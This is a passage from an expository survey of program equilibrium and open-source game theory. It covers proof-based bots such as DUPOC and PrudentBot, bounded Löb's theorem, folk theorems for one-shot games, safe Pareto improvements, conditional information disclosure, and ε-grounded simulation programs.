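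The project also corrected a 2022 example, DIMCID, a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues said that it would cooperate with CooperateBot, which is the natural reading. But in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true if DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects is therefore enough to make it defect. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so DIMCID then defects against everyone. Specialists in these programs got a one-line rule wrong, so it is hard to expect ordinary authors to predict what their own programs will do.

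These are theorems about what the programs would do. Nobody ran the searches, which Duclaux and colleagues call finite but computationally impractical. Where an outcome depends on the bounded version of Löb's theorem, they prove that a sufficient budget exists but do not calculate how large it is. The Lean work therefore makes the mathematics more trustworthy but does not answer Oesterheld's objection about the computation required.

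### Proving that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs. The other nine all depend on whether one program can prove that another program's search fails.

The difficulty is in proving that a program takes its default action. DUPOC defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation finds nothing. To prove this defection, another program has to show that no string of up to k symbols is a valid proof that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof always exists, since one could write out a check of every string, but that proof would be astronomically long. A program with the same budget as DUPOC needs a proof of at most k symbols, which may not exist.

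When a program's proof search fails, there is not always a proof within the same budget that the program takes its default action. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If every failed search came with a proof of at most k symbols that the program takes its default action, there would be such a proof that this program defects. Its search would then have found that proof, which contradicts the fact that the search fails.

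DUPOC's failed search against DefectBot might be easier to certify than this example, which was built to be difficult. But proving that the search fails also proves a limited form of consistency, namely that no proof slightly shorter than k symbols derives a contradiction in the system. If there were such a proof, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so the search would succeed.

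By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove that it has no contradictions, but it can prove, for a given n, that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the length of such a proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, though that power may be small. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it is still unknown whether about n symbols are enough, a question they call the *bounded consistency problem*. If about n symbols are not enough, all nine undecided searches fail, so showing that any of them succeeds would also settle the problem.

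### PrudentBot with a budget

The original PrudentBot avoids this obstacle by using the stronger system PA+1 to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when proofs have a budget, the equivalent of using a stronger system is using a larger budget.

They define a bounded PrudentBot that applies both of the original's tests within k symbols. The program exists and always finishes, which answers the ninth open problem as Critch and colleagues worded it. Whether it is any good depends on the proof of failure. These are the payoffs when both programs have the same large budget, with PrudentBot's first:

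| Opponent | If the proof of failure doesn't fit | If it fits |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| DUPOC | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| CUPOD | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the proof fits, the bounded PrudentBot treats CooperateBot, DUPOC and its own copies as the original treated their unlimited versions. If it does not, PrudentBot defects against DUPOC and its own copies. It would then exploit unconditional cooperators but lose cooperation with the programs most like itself, and a programmer who expected to meet such programs would do better with plain DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues assume in most of their calculations that the proof does not fit, but they call this a convention and repeat the calculations with the opposite assumption.

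A PrudentBot with a second, much larger budget for the test against DefectBot could eventually certify DUPOC's failure by checking every string. But that proof would be exponentially long in k, which brings back the original problem of how much computation is needed. The results in the table apply to programs that share one budget, and programmers who have never spoken have no particular reason to choose the same one.

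### The ten open problems of 2022

Two of the problems involve programs that reason about "if" statements. One is DIMCID. The other is CIMCIC, "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation", which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Critch and colleagues had already shown that for large k it cooperates with its copies and with DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues report results on four of the ten problems:

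| | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a simpler proof of Löb's theorem, in which the whole proof refers to itself? | None |
| 2 | When will a population that contains DUPOCs evolve to reward cooperation that is easy to verify? | No general conditions |
| 3 | What happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD? | DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates |
| 4 | Can two DUPOCs run and cooperate on an ordinary computer? | None |
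| 5 | What happens when CUPOD meets CIMCIC? | Three outcomes remain possible, depending on proofs of failure |
| 6 | What happens when DUPOC meets DIMCID? | Both defect for large k |
| 7 | Is there a full version of provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths? | None |
| 8 | Can a program calculate the budget needed for each match? | None |
| 9 | Is there a bounded PrudentBot? | Yes, but its cooperation with DUPOC depends on a proof of failure |
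| 10 | Can a program aim for mutual cooperation first and mutual defection second when there is a third, more harmful action? | None |

Problems 4 and 8 matter most for anyone who wants to use these programs, because they concern how large a budget has to be and whether a real machine can supply it. Problem 10 is difficult even with ample computing power. With two actions, a program needs to look for only one kind of proof and can treat the other action as its default. With three, it has to choose what to try next if its first search fails, and its opponent may need to prove that the search failed before responding.

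## Games with more actions, unequal players and private information

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case for programs that reason about each other because each player has only two actions, both players are in the same position, and both know the payoffs. Most games lack at least one of these features. Tennenholtz showed that good equilibria exist in such games too, but explaining how independently written programs would arrive at the same equilibrium is much harder.

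### A folk theorem for a single round

Game theorists use the name *folk theorem* for results of a certain form: any feasible combination of payoffs can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. Player i's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player i, if player i responds as well as possible:

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

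Here sᵢ is what player i does, s₋ᵢ is what all the others do (which may be random), and uᵢ is player i's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, because a player who faces a defector can get 1 by defecting too.

Folk theorems usually concern repeated games, in which players can punish a defection in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved one for games that the players play only once:

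1. The authors agree on a profile, which gives every player an action or a probability for each action.
2. For each player i, they work out how the others would have to act to hold i to vᵢ.
3. They all submit the same file, which contains the profile and the punishments. Each copy compares the other files with its own.
4. If all the files match, each copy plays its part of the profile. If only player i's file differs, the others play their parts in punishing i.

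An author who submits a different file gets at most vᵢ, and the profile gives at least that much, so no author gains by switching. CliqueBot is the simplest case, with mutual cooperation as the profile and defection as the punishment.

The theorem covers any finite number of players and actions. The players can be in different positions, because each copy looks up its own player number and acts on the instructions for that number. The construction deters authors who deviate alone, but not coalitions. When a punishment is random, the deviator's program can read the probabilities in the code but not the result of the draw. The players draw independently, so the theorem does not cover agreements that depend on a shared coin toss.

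Tennenholtz's programs compare files, which makes them fragile. Oesterheld told Filan that nobody has published a full folk theorem for proof-based programs, even with a shared source of randomness, although he is fairly sure that one holds. Simulation-based programs already have a full folk theorem when they share a source of randomness.

### Many equilibria and no way to choose

Oesterheld has mixed feelings about folk theorems, which game theorists often welcome, because a result that allows almost anything also allows many bad outcomes. In his example, one player of the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the full cooperator gets 1.2 and the other player gets 2.4. The full cooperator can't do better by submitting a different file, because the other program would then defect, leaving the full cooperator with at most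 1.

The Prisoner's Dilemma at least has an obvious fair outcome. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use a game without one. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot:

| | Column picks slot 1 | Column picks slot 2 | Column picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
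| Row picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Row picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meeting in slot 1 or slot 2 is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other, but Row prefers slot 1 and Column prefers slot 2. Each player's minimax payoff is 3/7. The opponent can hold a player to this by choosing the player's favourite slot with probability 1/7 and each of the others with probability 3/7. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore implies that the program game has an equilibrium for meeting in each of the three slots, and many others in which the players randomise and often miss each other, but it gives no reason to expect any particular one.

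The players could each get 2 on average by tossing a shared coin to choose between slots 1 and 2. If each player tosses their own coin instead, they meet only half the time and get 1 each on average. No pair of independent lotteries gives both players the same average payoff above 1.

Players can still clash when their programs read each other's code. Suppose Row expects Column to submit a program that chooses slot 2 unless it faces the exact file "always slot 1", in which case it chooses slot 1. Row's best reply is then "always slot 1". If Column makes the same guess about Row with the slots reversed, and so submits "always slot 2", the two do not meet and both get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a *subjective equilibrium* because each player has chosen the best program given their beliefs about the other, though here those beliefs are wrong.

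### Proofs in order of preference

With three actions, a program may need a second search after its first one fails. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has a third action, encroachment (E), which is more tempting and more harmful than defection:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column encroaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 4 |
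| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row encroaches | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Encroaching is the best reply to every action, so without programs both players encroach and get 0. A sensible program would aim for mutual cooperation, settle for mutual defection, and encroach only if it can get neither. Critch and colleagues call such a program CDEBot. They want it to cooperate with DUPOC and to reach mutual defection with EUPOD ("Encroach Unless Proof Of Defection"). EUPOD is DUPOC with each action replaced by the next worse one.

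The match with EUPOD is the difficult one. To get mutual defection from Löb's theorem, the proof system has to show that if mutual defection is provable, both programs defect. EUPOD defects if it can prove that CDEBot will. But CDEBot defects only if it has also failed to find a proof of mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is plainly false, because EUPOD's code contains no instruction to cooperate. But to show that CDEBot finds no proof of it, the system would have to prove that it does not prove this falsehood, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

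With unlimited computing power, CDEBot can avoid this problem by using two proof systems, as PrudentBot does. It can look for a proof of mutual cooperation in PA and a proof of mutual defection in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. If EUPOD also uses PA+1, then PA+1 can prove that CDEBot's search for mutual cooperation fails, and mutual defection follows by Löb's theorem. When the proof search is limited, the budget needed depends on the bounded consistency problem, which is unsolved. Building a working version of CDEBot is the tenth of Critch and colleagues' open problems.

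CDEBot and its opponents at least agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. In the scheduling game, the players would search in opposite orders. Suppose each author submits a program with unlimited computing power that does the following:

1. It looks in PA for a proof that both programs choose its author's favourite slot, and chooses that slot if it finds one.
2. Otherwise, it looks in PA+1 for a proof that both choose the other author's favourite, and chooses that slot if it finds one.
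3. Otherwise, it chooses slot 3.

The method of levels used earlier for modal agents gives the result:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row's program | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
| Column's program | Slot 2 | Slot 1 | Slot 3 |

At level 0 everything counts as provable, so each program chooses its own author's favourite. That mismatch rules out the proofs in PA at every higher level. Level 0 doesn't count for PA+1, so at level 1 each program chooses the other author's favourite, and their choices differ again. From level 2 on, both of each program's searches fail, so both programs choose slot 3.

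The authors get 1 each, even though both programs were willing to accept the other side's favourite slot. If both programs had looked for slot 1 first, they would have met there and the authors would have got 3 and 1. The authors avoid getting 0 only because their programs share a default. If each program defaulted to its own author's favourite, the programs would not meet. So authors are already bargaining when they choose the order in which their programs look for proofs.

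### Modal agents for any game

Alex Mennen extended the definition of modal agents to arbitrary games in *Modal Combat for arbitrary games*. An agent for player i has a finite list of statements of the form "player t takes action s when Y plays in position i", where Y is either the agent itself or a simpler agent for the same position. It also has one formula for each of player i's actions. The formulas can refer only to what is provable about the statements, and provability logic must prove that exactly one formula is true. The agent takes the action whose formula is true. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single formula for cooperation is enough, because the agent defects whenever that formula is false.

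The extension has a problem in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the two match and player 2 wins if they differ. Mennen proved that the version with modal agents has no equilibrium, even if the authors choose their agents at random. However one author randomises, a finite list of agents accounts for nearly all of the probability, and the other author can write an agent that beats every agent on that list. In an equilibrium, each author would therefore have to be almost certain to win, which is impossible because only one of them can win.

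This happens because modal agents are deterministic. Mennen addresses this by letting an agent choose among finitely many lotteries over its actions. Every game then trivially has an equilibrium, because the players can submit agents that ignore each other and play an equilibrium of the base game.

Such an equilibrium can be improved on if some other profile is better for everyone. Each author submits an agent that plays its part of the better profile if it can prove that all the others will play theirs, and otherwise behaves like its author's old agent. By Löb's theorem, the new agents find these proofs and reach the better profile. An author who deviates gains nothing, because the other agents then behave like the old ones, which were already in equilibrium. This extends FairBot's idea to any finite number of players, with the old equilibrium in place of defection.

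It still falls short of full efficiency in some games. Mennen changes the Prisoner's Dilemma so that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10, while the cooperator still gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, but choosing at random which player exploits the other would give each an average of 5. If the players randomise independently, the best they can both get is 23/7, or about 3.29.

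Modal agents can do better because each can detect which agent the other author has drawn, so the authors' random choices can serve as a shared coin flip. Mennen proved that any joint lottery over actions can arise this way, and that this game has an equilibrium in which each player gets 5. But in that equilibrium both authors draw from an infinite list of increasingly complicated agents. Mennen also proved that if the agents' complexity is bounded, no equilibrium of this game is fully efficient, even if the agents can randomise.

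Mennen had wanted to know whether every game has an efficient equilibrium of this kind. If not, he thought, modal agents might be a "one-act pony" that performs badly outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. He found it plausible that every game has one, but was unsure what to conclude if some of these equilibria require unlimited complexity. A commenter on the post doubted that the approach was worth developing further and preferred to study decision theory with logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. An equilibrium that requires infinitely many programs has little practical use, since independent authors are unlikely to arrive at it by chance.

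### Enforcement and fairness

All these constructions take the outcome as given. In Tennenholtz's construction, the players agree on a profile before they write the file. In Mennen's, someone has to choose which improvement the agents will look for. Proofs are a less fragile way to enforce an agreement than comparing files, but neither method determines what the agreement should be. Löb's theorem helps only with enforcement, so choosing a fair outcome remains a separate problem.

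A program that has no standard of fairness and just proves which action gives its author the most does not avoid the problem. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they named in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose also that a program names 5 against its own copy and makes the best reply to any opponent that always names the same number. Against "always 9", it names 1. Two copies are not in equilibrium, because either author could switch to "always 9" and get 9 dollars instead of 5.

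To prevent this, the program has to turn down a dollar it could have had. It needs a rule about which demands to reject, and such a rule is a standard of fairness. If the two programs use different standards, they may reject each other's offers and both get nothing. The logic of proofs alone is unlikely to supply the right standard for every game.

This objection seems right, and it limits what the existence theorems can support. A proof-based program can help its author reach a good outcome that the other author's program is also written to reach. When the authors want different outcomes, a stronger proof system or a larger budget does not determine which author should give way. They might still be able to reduce their losses from disagreement without first agreeing on what is fair.

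### Programs that accept several outcomes

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do this with *safe Pareto improvements*, an idea from Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to all the players' programs that never leaves anyone worse off than the original programs would have, and sometimes leaves someone better off. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could tell their negotiators to hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Each side is then as likely to get the territory as before, and both avoid the damage of a war.

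In a program game, authors can get this effect by adding a renegotiation step to whatever programs they would have submitted anyway:

1. The program checks whether its opponent also has a renegotiation step. If not, it runs its original program.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they do what the original programs would have done.

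In the scheduling game, both authors might propose slot 3 whenever their original programs choose different slots. Both can still demand their favourite slot, but if their demands clash, each gets 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a willingness to renegotiate need not weaken an author's bargaining position, assuming that opponents do not punish it. That is, an opponent that does not renegotiate with a program must treat it just as it would treat the same program without the renegotiation step. Under this assumption, each author does at least as well with some renegotiation step as without one.

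The players also have to propose the same improvement, which looks like the original bargaining problem. The programs can reduce this difficulty by accepting sets of outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule that both programs share picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Suppose Row's program accepts 3 for Row and 1 for Column, and any outcome that gives neither player more. Column's program accepts 1 for Row and 3 for Column, and again any outcome that gives neither player more. The best outcome in both sets is 1 each. Row still has a chance of getting 3, because a more generous Column could also accept the outcome that gives Row 3 and Column 1.

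The sets also have to depend on the opponent's program. If Row accepted an outcome with a payoff of 1 against every opponent, the shared rule might pick that outcome even when the opponent would have agreed to a better one for Row. Row's program therefore adds that outcome only against opponents with which it would otherwise do worse.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the scheduling game. The guarantee also assumes that an opponent who sees the extra outcomes in a program's set will not respond by withdrawing outcomes from its own. They find this plausible because the extra outcomes give the opponent no more than its own guaranteed payoff, unless it was already getting more, so it would gain nothing by withdrawing outcomes. They leave open which realistic conditions would violate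 their assumptions.

The value of the guarantee depends on the game. In the scheduling game, it gives the players a total of 2, whereas meeting in slot 1 or slot 2 would give them a total of 4. In the game with 10 dollars, it gives each player nothing, because one efficient outcome gives all the money to the other player. It also gives nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because the outcome where one player cooperates and the other defects is efficient, and the cooperator gets 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players do not always have an incentive to agree on anything better than the guaranteed payoffs.

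Safe Pareto improvements therefore answer part of the objection. They can reduce the losses from a clash between two standards of fairness, but the programs' authors still have to bargain over everything above the guarantee. The method also requires some prior agreement, because each program has to recognise the other's renegotiation step and use the same rule for picking from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither program's author has a reason to prefer one rule over another, since each can adjust their set to compensate, so choosing a rule is like choosing a programming language. That makes agreement easier, but authors who have never spoken could still choose different rules.

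### When payoffs are private

So far, the players have known each other's payoffs. But an author can publish a program without revealing everything that affects the outcome, and the hidden information can prevent an agreement that both sides would prefer.

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 10, and each would lose 2 by going to war, whoever wins. B knows whether its chance of winning is 80% or 20%, but A considers the two equally likely. A strong B expects 8 − 2 = 6 from a war, and a weak B expects 2 − 2 = 0. If A offers B a share worth 6, B accepts either way and A keeps 4. If A offers almost nothing, a weak B accepts and A keeps about 10, while a strong B fights and A expects 2 − 2 = 0. The low offer gives A about 5 on average, so A makes it, and half the time the countries fight a war that reduces their combined payoff by 4.

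A strong B could avoid the war by showing A its military plans, but A could use them to win. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a framework for program games with private information, in which a program can reveal what it knows only if the other player's program meets some condition. B's program would release the plans only if A's code showed that A would use them to work out a settlement and not to attack. B's program can check this before revealing anything, whereas ordinary negotiators cannot easily rely on such a promise.

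This works only if A can verify the plans, because a weak B would otherwise send forged ones and claim a share worth 6. B also has to store the secret outside the code it publishes, or A would learn it by reading the program, whether or not the condition held. Even after an honest disclosure, the two still have to bargain over the 4 that they save by not fighting, since a strong B would accept any share worth more than 6 and A would accept any settlement that leaves it more than 0.

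The guarantee from safe Pareto improvements does not yet cover games with private information, because DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that everyone knows the payoffs. They expect the 2023 framework could extend their method to these games. They also note that this is more complicated when one player moves first, because the decision to include a renegotiation step could reveal something to the other player.

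*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical, and that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Both objections apply to every program game, but they are more serious when information is private, because an organisation with a secret to protect has more reason to keep its code secret too. The other side then cannot check the condition for disclosure.

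## Repeated games and programs that simulate each other

Players who meet repeatedly can often cooperate without reading each other's code, because each can respond to what the other did last time. The best-known strategy for this is *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

Whether tit for tat deters defection depends on how much the players care about later rounds. Suppose that a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. This *discount factor* δ lies between 0 and 1, and it can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. Two players who use tit for tat get 2 in every round. Someone who always defects against tit for tat gets 3 once and 1 in each later round, which is worth as much as a steady payoff of

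3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ.

This is at most 2 when δ is at least 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation is equivalent to a steady payoff of 3/(1 + δ), which exceeds 2 only if δ is below 1/2.

There are three ways to combine readable code with repeated games. Each program's author might submit one program to play all the rounds, or might replace it between rounds. The programs might also play only one real round and imitate a repeated-game strategy by simulating each other.

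### One program for all the rounds

Suppose two programs play 100 rounds, and each can read the other's code and the record of earlier rounds. Consider a version of FairBot that cooperates in a round if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it in all 100 rounds. Let A be "the first program cooperates in every round" and B be "the second program cooperates in every round". If PA proves B, the first program's test succeeds in every round, so A is true. Likewise, if PA proves A, then B is true. The one-round argument for two FairBots starts from the same two implications, so Löb's theorem again gives a proof that both programs cooperate, this time in every round.

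The argument depends on showing that a proof of B leads the first program to cooperate in every round. This is easy here because the program applies the same test each time. It is harder if the program also reacts to earlier rounds. Suppose it searches for the proof before round 1 and defects forever after any defection. The argument then needs induction. It must show that both programs cooperate in round 1 if the proofs exist, and that both cooperate in round t + 1 if neither has defected through round t.

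If the game has no last round, one finite proof in PA must cover every round. Separate proofs for round 1, round 2 and so on are not enough, because PA can sometimes prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself.

A small exception in a program's code can prevent cooperation from the first round. If one line makes the program defect in round 100, the claim that it always cooperates is false, so the version of FairBot described above defects against it in all 100 rounds. A version that tested each round separately would avoid this. Against an opponent that applies the same test but always defects in round 100, it would cooperate in the first 99 rounds and defect in the last.

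Both versions deter the last-round defection. An author whose program cooperates throughout gets a total of 200. If it defects in round 100, the author gets 199 against the program that tests each round separately and 100 against the one that demands cooperation in every round. In an ordinary game with a known last round, nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect there. That leaves no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to round 1. Programs submitted in advance avoid this because the opponent can find the planned defection before play begins.

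### Replacing programs between rounds

A proof about a program holds only for that program. FairBot might prove today that its opponent's code cooperates in every round it runs. If the opponent's author installs different code tomorrow, the theorem will still be true of the old code, but it won't show that the new code cooperates.

What happens then depends on when the players read the code. If they read it again before each round, and nobody can change it between the reading and the move, each round is a new one-shot program game. An author who replaces FairBot with DefectBot gets 1 in that round instead of 2. But an author who can make the change after the opponent has read the code gets 3. The opponent can respond only by refusing to cooperate in later rounds, so the deception is worth 3 − 2δ, which is more than the 2 from continued cooperation whenever δ is below 1/2. The same threshold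 applies to defecting against tit for tat, so readable code adds nothing to ordinary repetition if authors can replace it secretly.

Authors could try to make proofs cover future versions by publishing a program that controls updates. It might install a new version only after proving that the version will cooperate with the same opponents. Opponents would then reason about the updater, which stays in place for all rounds.

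This runs into another consequence of Löb's theorem. If the new version will act on proofs, the updater would ideally prove beforehand that whatever the new version proves is true. But a proof system can establish "if this is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Filan recalls that researchers called this the Löbian obstacle, and suspects that their work on it led them to proof-based cooperation. An updater can avoid the obstacle by checking each new version's behaviour directly, but this limits it to versions it can fully analyse. When people rewrite their programs freely, or have language models do it after each round, there is no fixed update rule to prove anything about.

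### Tit for tat in a single round

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) turned tit for tat into a program for a game with only one round. Oesterheld's *ε-grounded FairBot* runs the opponent's program and copies its action, but avoids an endless loop with a small probability ε of not running anything:

1. With probability ε, it cooperates.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and does whatever that program does.

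When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each call has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last call cooperates and each earlier call copies the next one's action, so both copies always cooperate and each author gets 2.

Suppose one author switches to DefectBot. The ε-grounded program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection, so DefectBot gets

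3ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

This is no more than 2 if ε is at most 1/2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either, because if the new program cooperates with probability p, its author gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which increases with p when ε is below 1/2. So two copies are a program equilibrium when 0 < ε ≤ 1/2.

The payoff 1 + 2ε equals 3 − 2δ when δ = 1 − ε, because the chain of simulations works like a repeated game. The innermost call, which cooperates without running anything, corresponds to round 1 of tit for tat. Each call further out copies the action from the round before, and only the outermost call produces a real action. The chance that the real action comes in round t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which is the weight that a player with discount factor 1 − ε gives to round t. Requiring ε to be at most 1/2 is therefore the same as requiring a discount factor of at least 1/2.

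*Robust program equilibrium* extends the method to other two-player games. The program needs one rule for what to do when it runs no simulation, and another for how to respond to the action it finds when it simulates the opponent. The resulting program inherits properties of the corresponding repeated-game strategy. For example, tit for tat loses slightly to a constant defector because it cooperates in the first round. The ε-grounded program has the same weakness and gets 1 − ε against DefectBot, whereas FairBot gets 1.

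Tit for tat and the ε-grounded program also cooperate with opponents that cooperate unconditionally. In a real repeated game, a player can test whether its opponent is unconditional by defecting in one round and watching the response. A program in a one-shot game has only one real action, so it cannot run this test.

Oesterheld told Filan that cooperating with CooperateBot may not be a mistake if its author is a strategist. The author may have chosen at random from a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot, in which each later program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. Defecting against CooperateBot would then gain 1 if the author drew CooperateBot, but would lose the opponent's cooperation if the author drew the next program. This is a reasonable argument for cooperating when the author is sophisticated, but it is much weaker in a tournament,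 where Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of entries would not work as intended.

### The cost of simulation

A call ends the chain with probability ε, so the expected number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. A smaller ε protects the author better against defectors but makes the chain longer:

| ε | Matching discount factor | Expected simulations | Author's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
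|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Filan finds it wasteful for two programs to call each other dozens of times just to pass back the same answer. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the calls. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also criticises simulation for its potentially long running time, but treats it as more intuitive than proof because it is so hard to prove what an arbitrary program will do.

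Even 99 simulations take far less computation than a blind proof search through 10⁴⁸ strings, provided that the opponent's program runs quickly. Simulation also works when the opponent's code is too complicated to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network. It may be impossible to prove anything about the network's output, but an ε-grounded program only has to run it.

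*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) deals with infinite regress by multiplying a player's payoff by a number slightly below 1, such as 1 − 10⁻¹², for each step of computation their program takes. At that rate, a trillion steps would leave about 37% of the payoff, and a search through 10⁴⁸ strings would leave practically nothing. A program that never finishes gets 0, so the player has a reason to submit a different one. The base game still has only one round, so the discount does not represent impatience about later rounds.

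Fortnow's programs first compare files, as CliqueBot does. If the opponent's file doesn't match, the program runs it and then chooses the action that is worst for the opponent. The programs are deterministic, so this simulation shows exactly what the opponent will do. In the scheduling game, a program could always pick a different slot from the deviator's and hold the deviator's payoff to 0. Tennenholtz's programs punish without knowing the deviator's choice, so the deviator still gets 3/7.

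The players can also create a shared coin toss without an outside source. Each puts a random string of bits in their file, and the programs combine the two strings so that the result is random as long as either string is. In the scheduling game, the players could use this to choose fairly between slots 1 and 2 and average almost 2 each. Using this method, Fortnow proved a folk theorem for two players, under mild conditions on the payoffs, but left open the case of more players. His construction avoids infinite loops but still needs matching files.

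### Longer histories and more players

The ε-grounded program responds to only one simulated move, so it can't imitate strategies that depend on the whole history, such as *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. A similar problem arises in games with more than two players, where a program's move may need to depend on what several opponents would do.

Simply running more simulations doesn't work. Suppose three programs each act at once with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise run both opponents. Each call then starts 1.8 new calls on average, so the number of calls tends to grow. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the process has at most a 1/9 chance of ever finishing.

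Their solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and acts at once if the first number is below ε. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. All these simulations end at the same point in the list, the first number below ε, so none of them can go on forever. The results give the program a complete history of imaginary earlier rounds. Many simulations are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the expected running time finite.

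Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for any finite number of players when all the players' programs receive the same list, ε is small enough, and each player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, theirs covers profiles that require a shared coin toss.

Programmers have to agree on more than they would with the original ε-grounded program. Their programs correspond exactly to a repeated game only if they use the same list and the same ε. Oesterheld says that programs with slightly different values of ε would still finish, but that it is harder to say what they would do. The programs also have to punish opponents for using private random numbers, because these could make a defection hard to detect. Filan objects that programmers might not coordinate on this rule, since using one's own random numbers seems innocent.

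### Without shared randomness

If the players have no common list of random numbers, each program must use its own when it runs the others. A simulated opponent might then act differently from the real one, which makes occasional defection hard to deter.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player trust game. Player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2, which doubles them to 6. Player 2 can then be fair, returning 4 and keeping 2, or greedy, keeping all 6. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulated action is fair. If player 2's program is greedy a quarter of the time, it passes this test with probability 3/4, and player 2 averages 2.25 dollars, more than the 2 dollars from always being fair. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2's average falls to about 1.69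 dollars, and this stricter test makes fairness an equilibrium.

Two independent simulations are possible here because player 2's program can be fair without simulating anyone. When all the players use the new ε-grounded programs, their simulations share most of the same random numbers. An opponent can tie its defection to one of those numbers, so that the defection shows up in all of a program's simulations or in none. These programs therefore cannot sustain fairness in the trust game.

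A folk theorem still holds for them, with any number of players, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one of these games, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

In other games, even cleverer simulations are not enough. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates, numbered 1 to 3, have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If more than one defects, the two lowest-numbered defectors get 14 each and the remaining pirate gets nothing. If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. So if pirate 1 or pirate 2 defects, the other two must both hire lawyers to keep that pirate from getting 14.

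With independent random numbers, the two often fail to act together. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, in a way that each of the others independently detects with probability 3/4. Pirate 1 averages 10.75 if those who detect it hire lawyers, and about 10.66 if they defect instead. Both are better than 10, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium for these programs.

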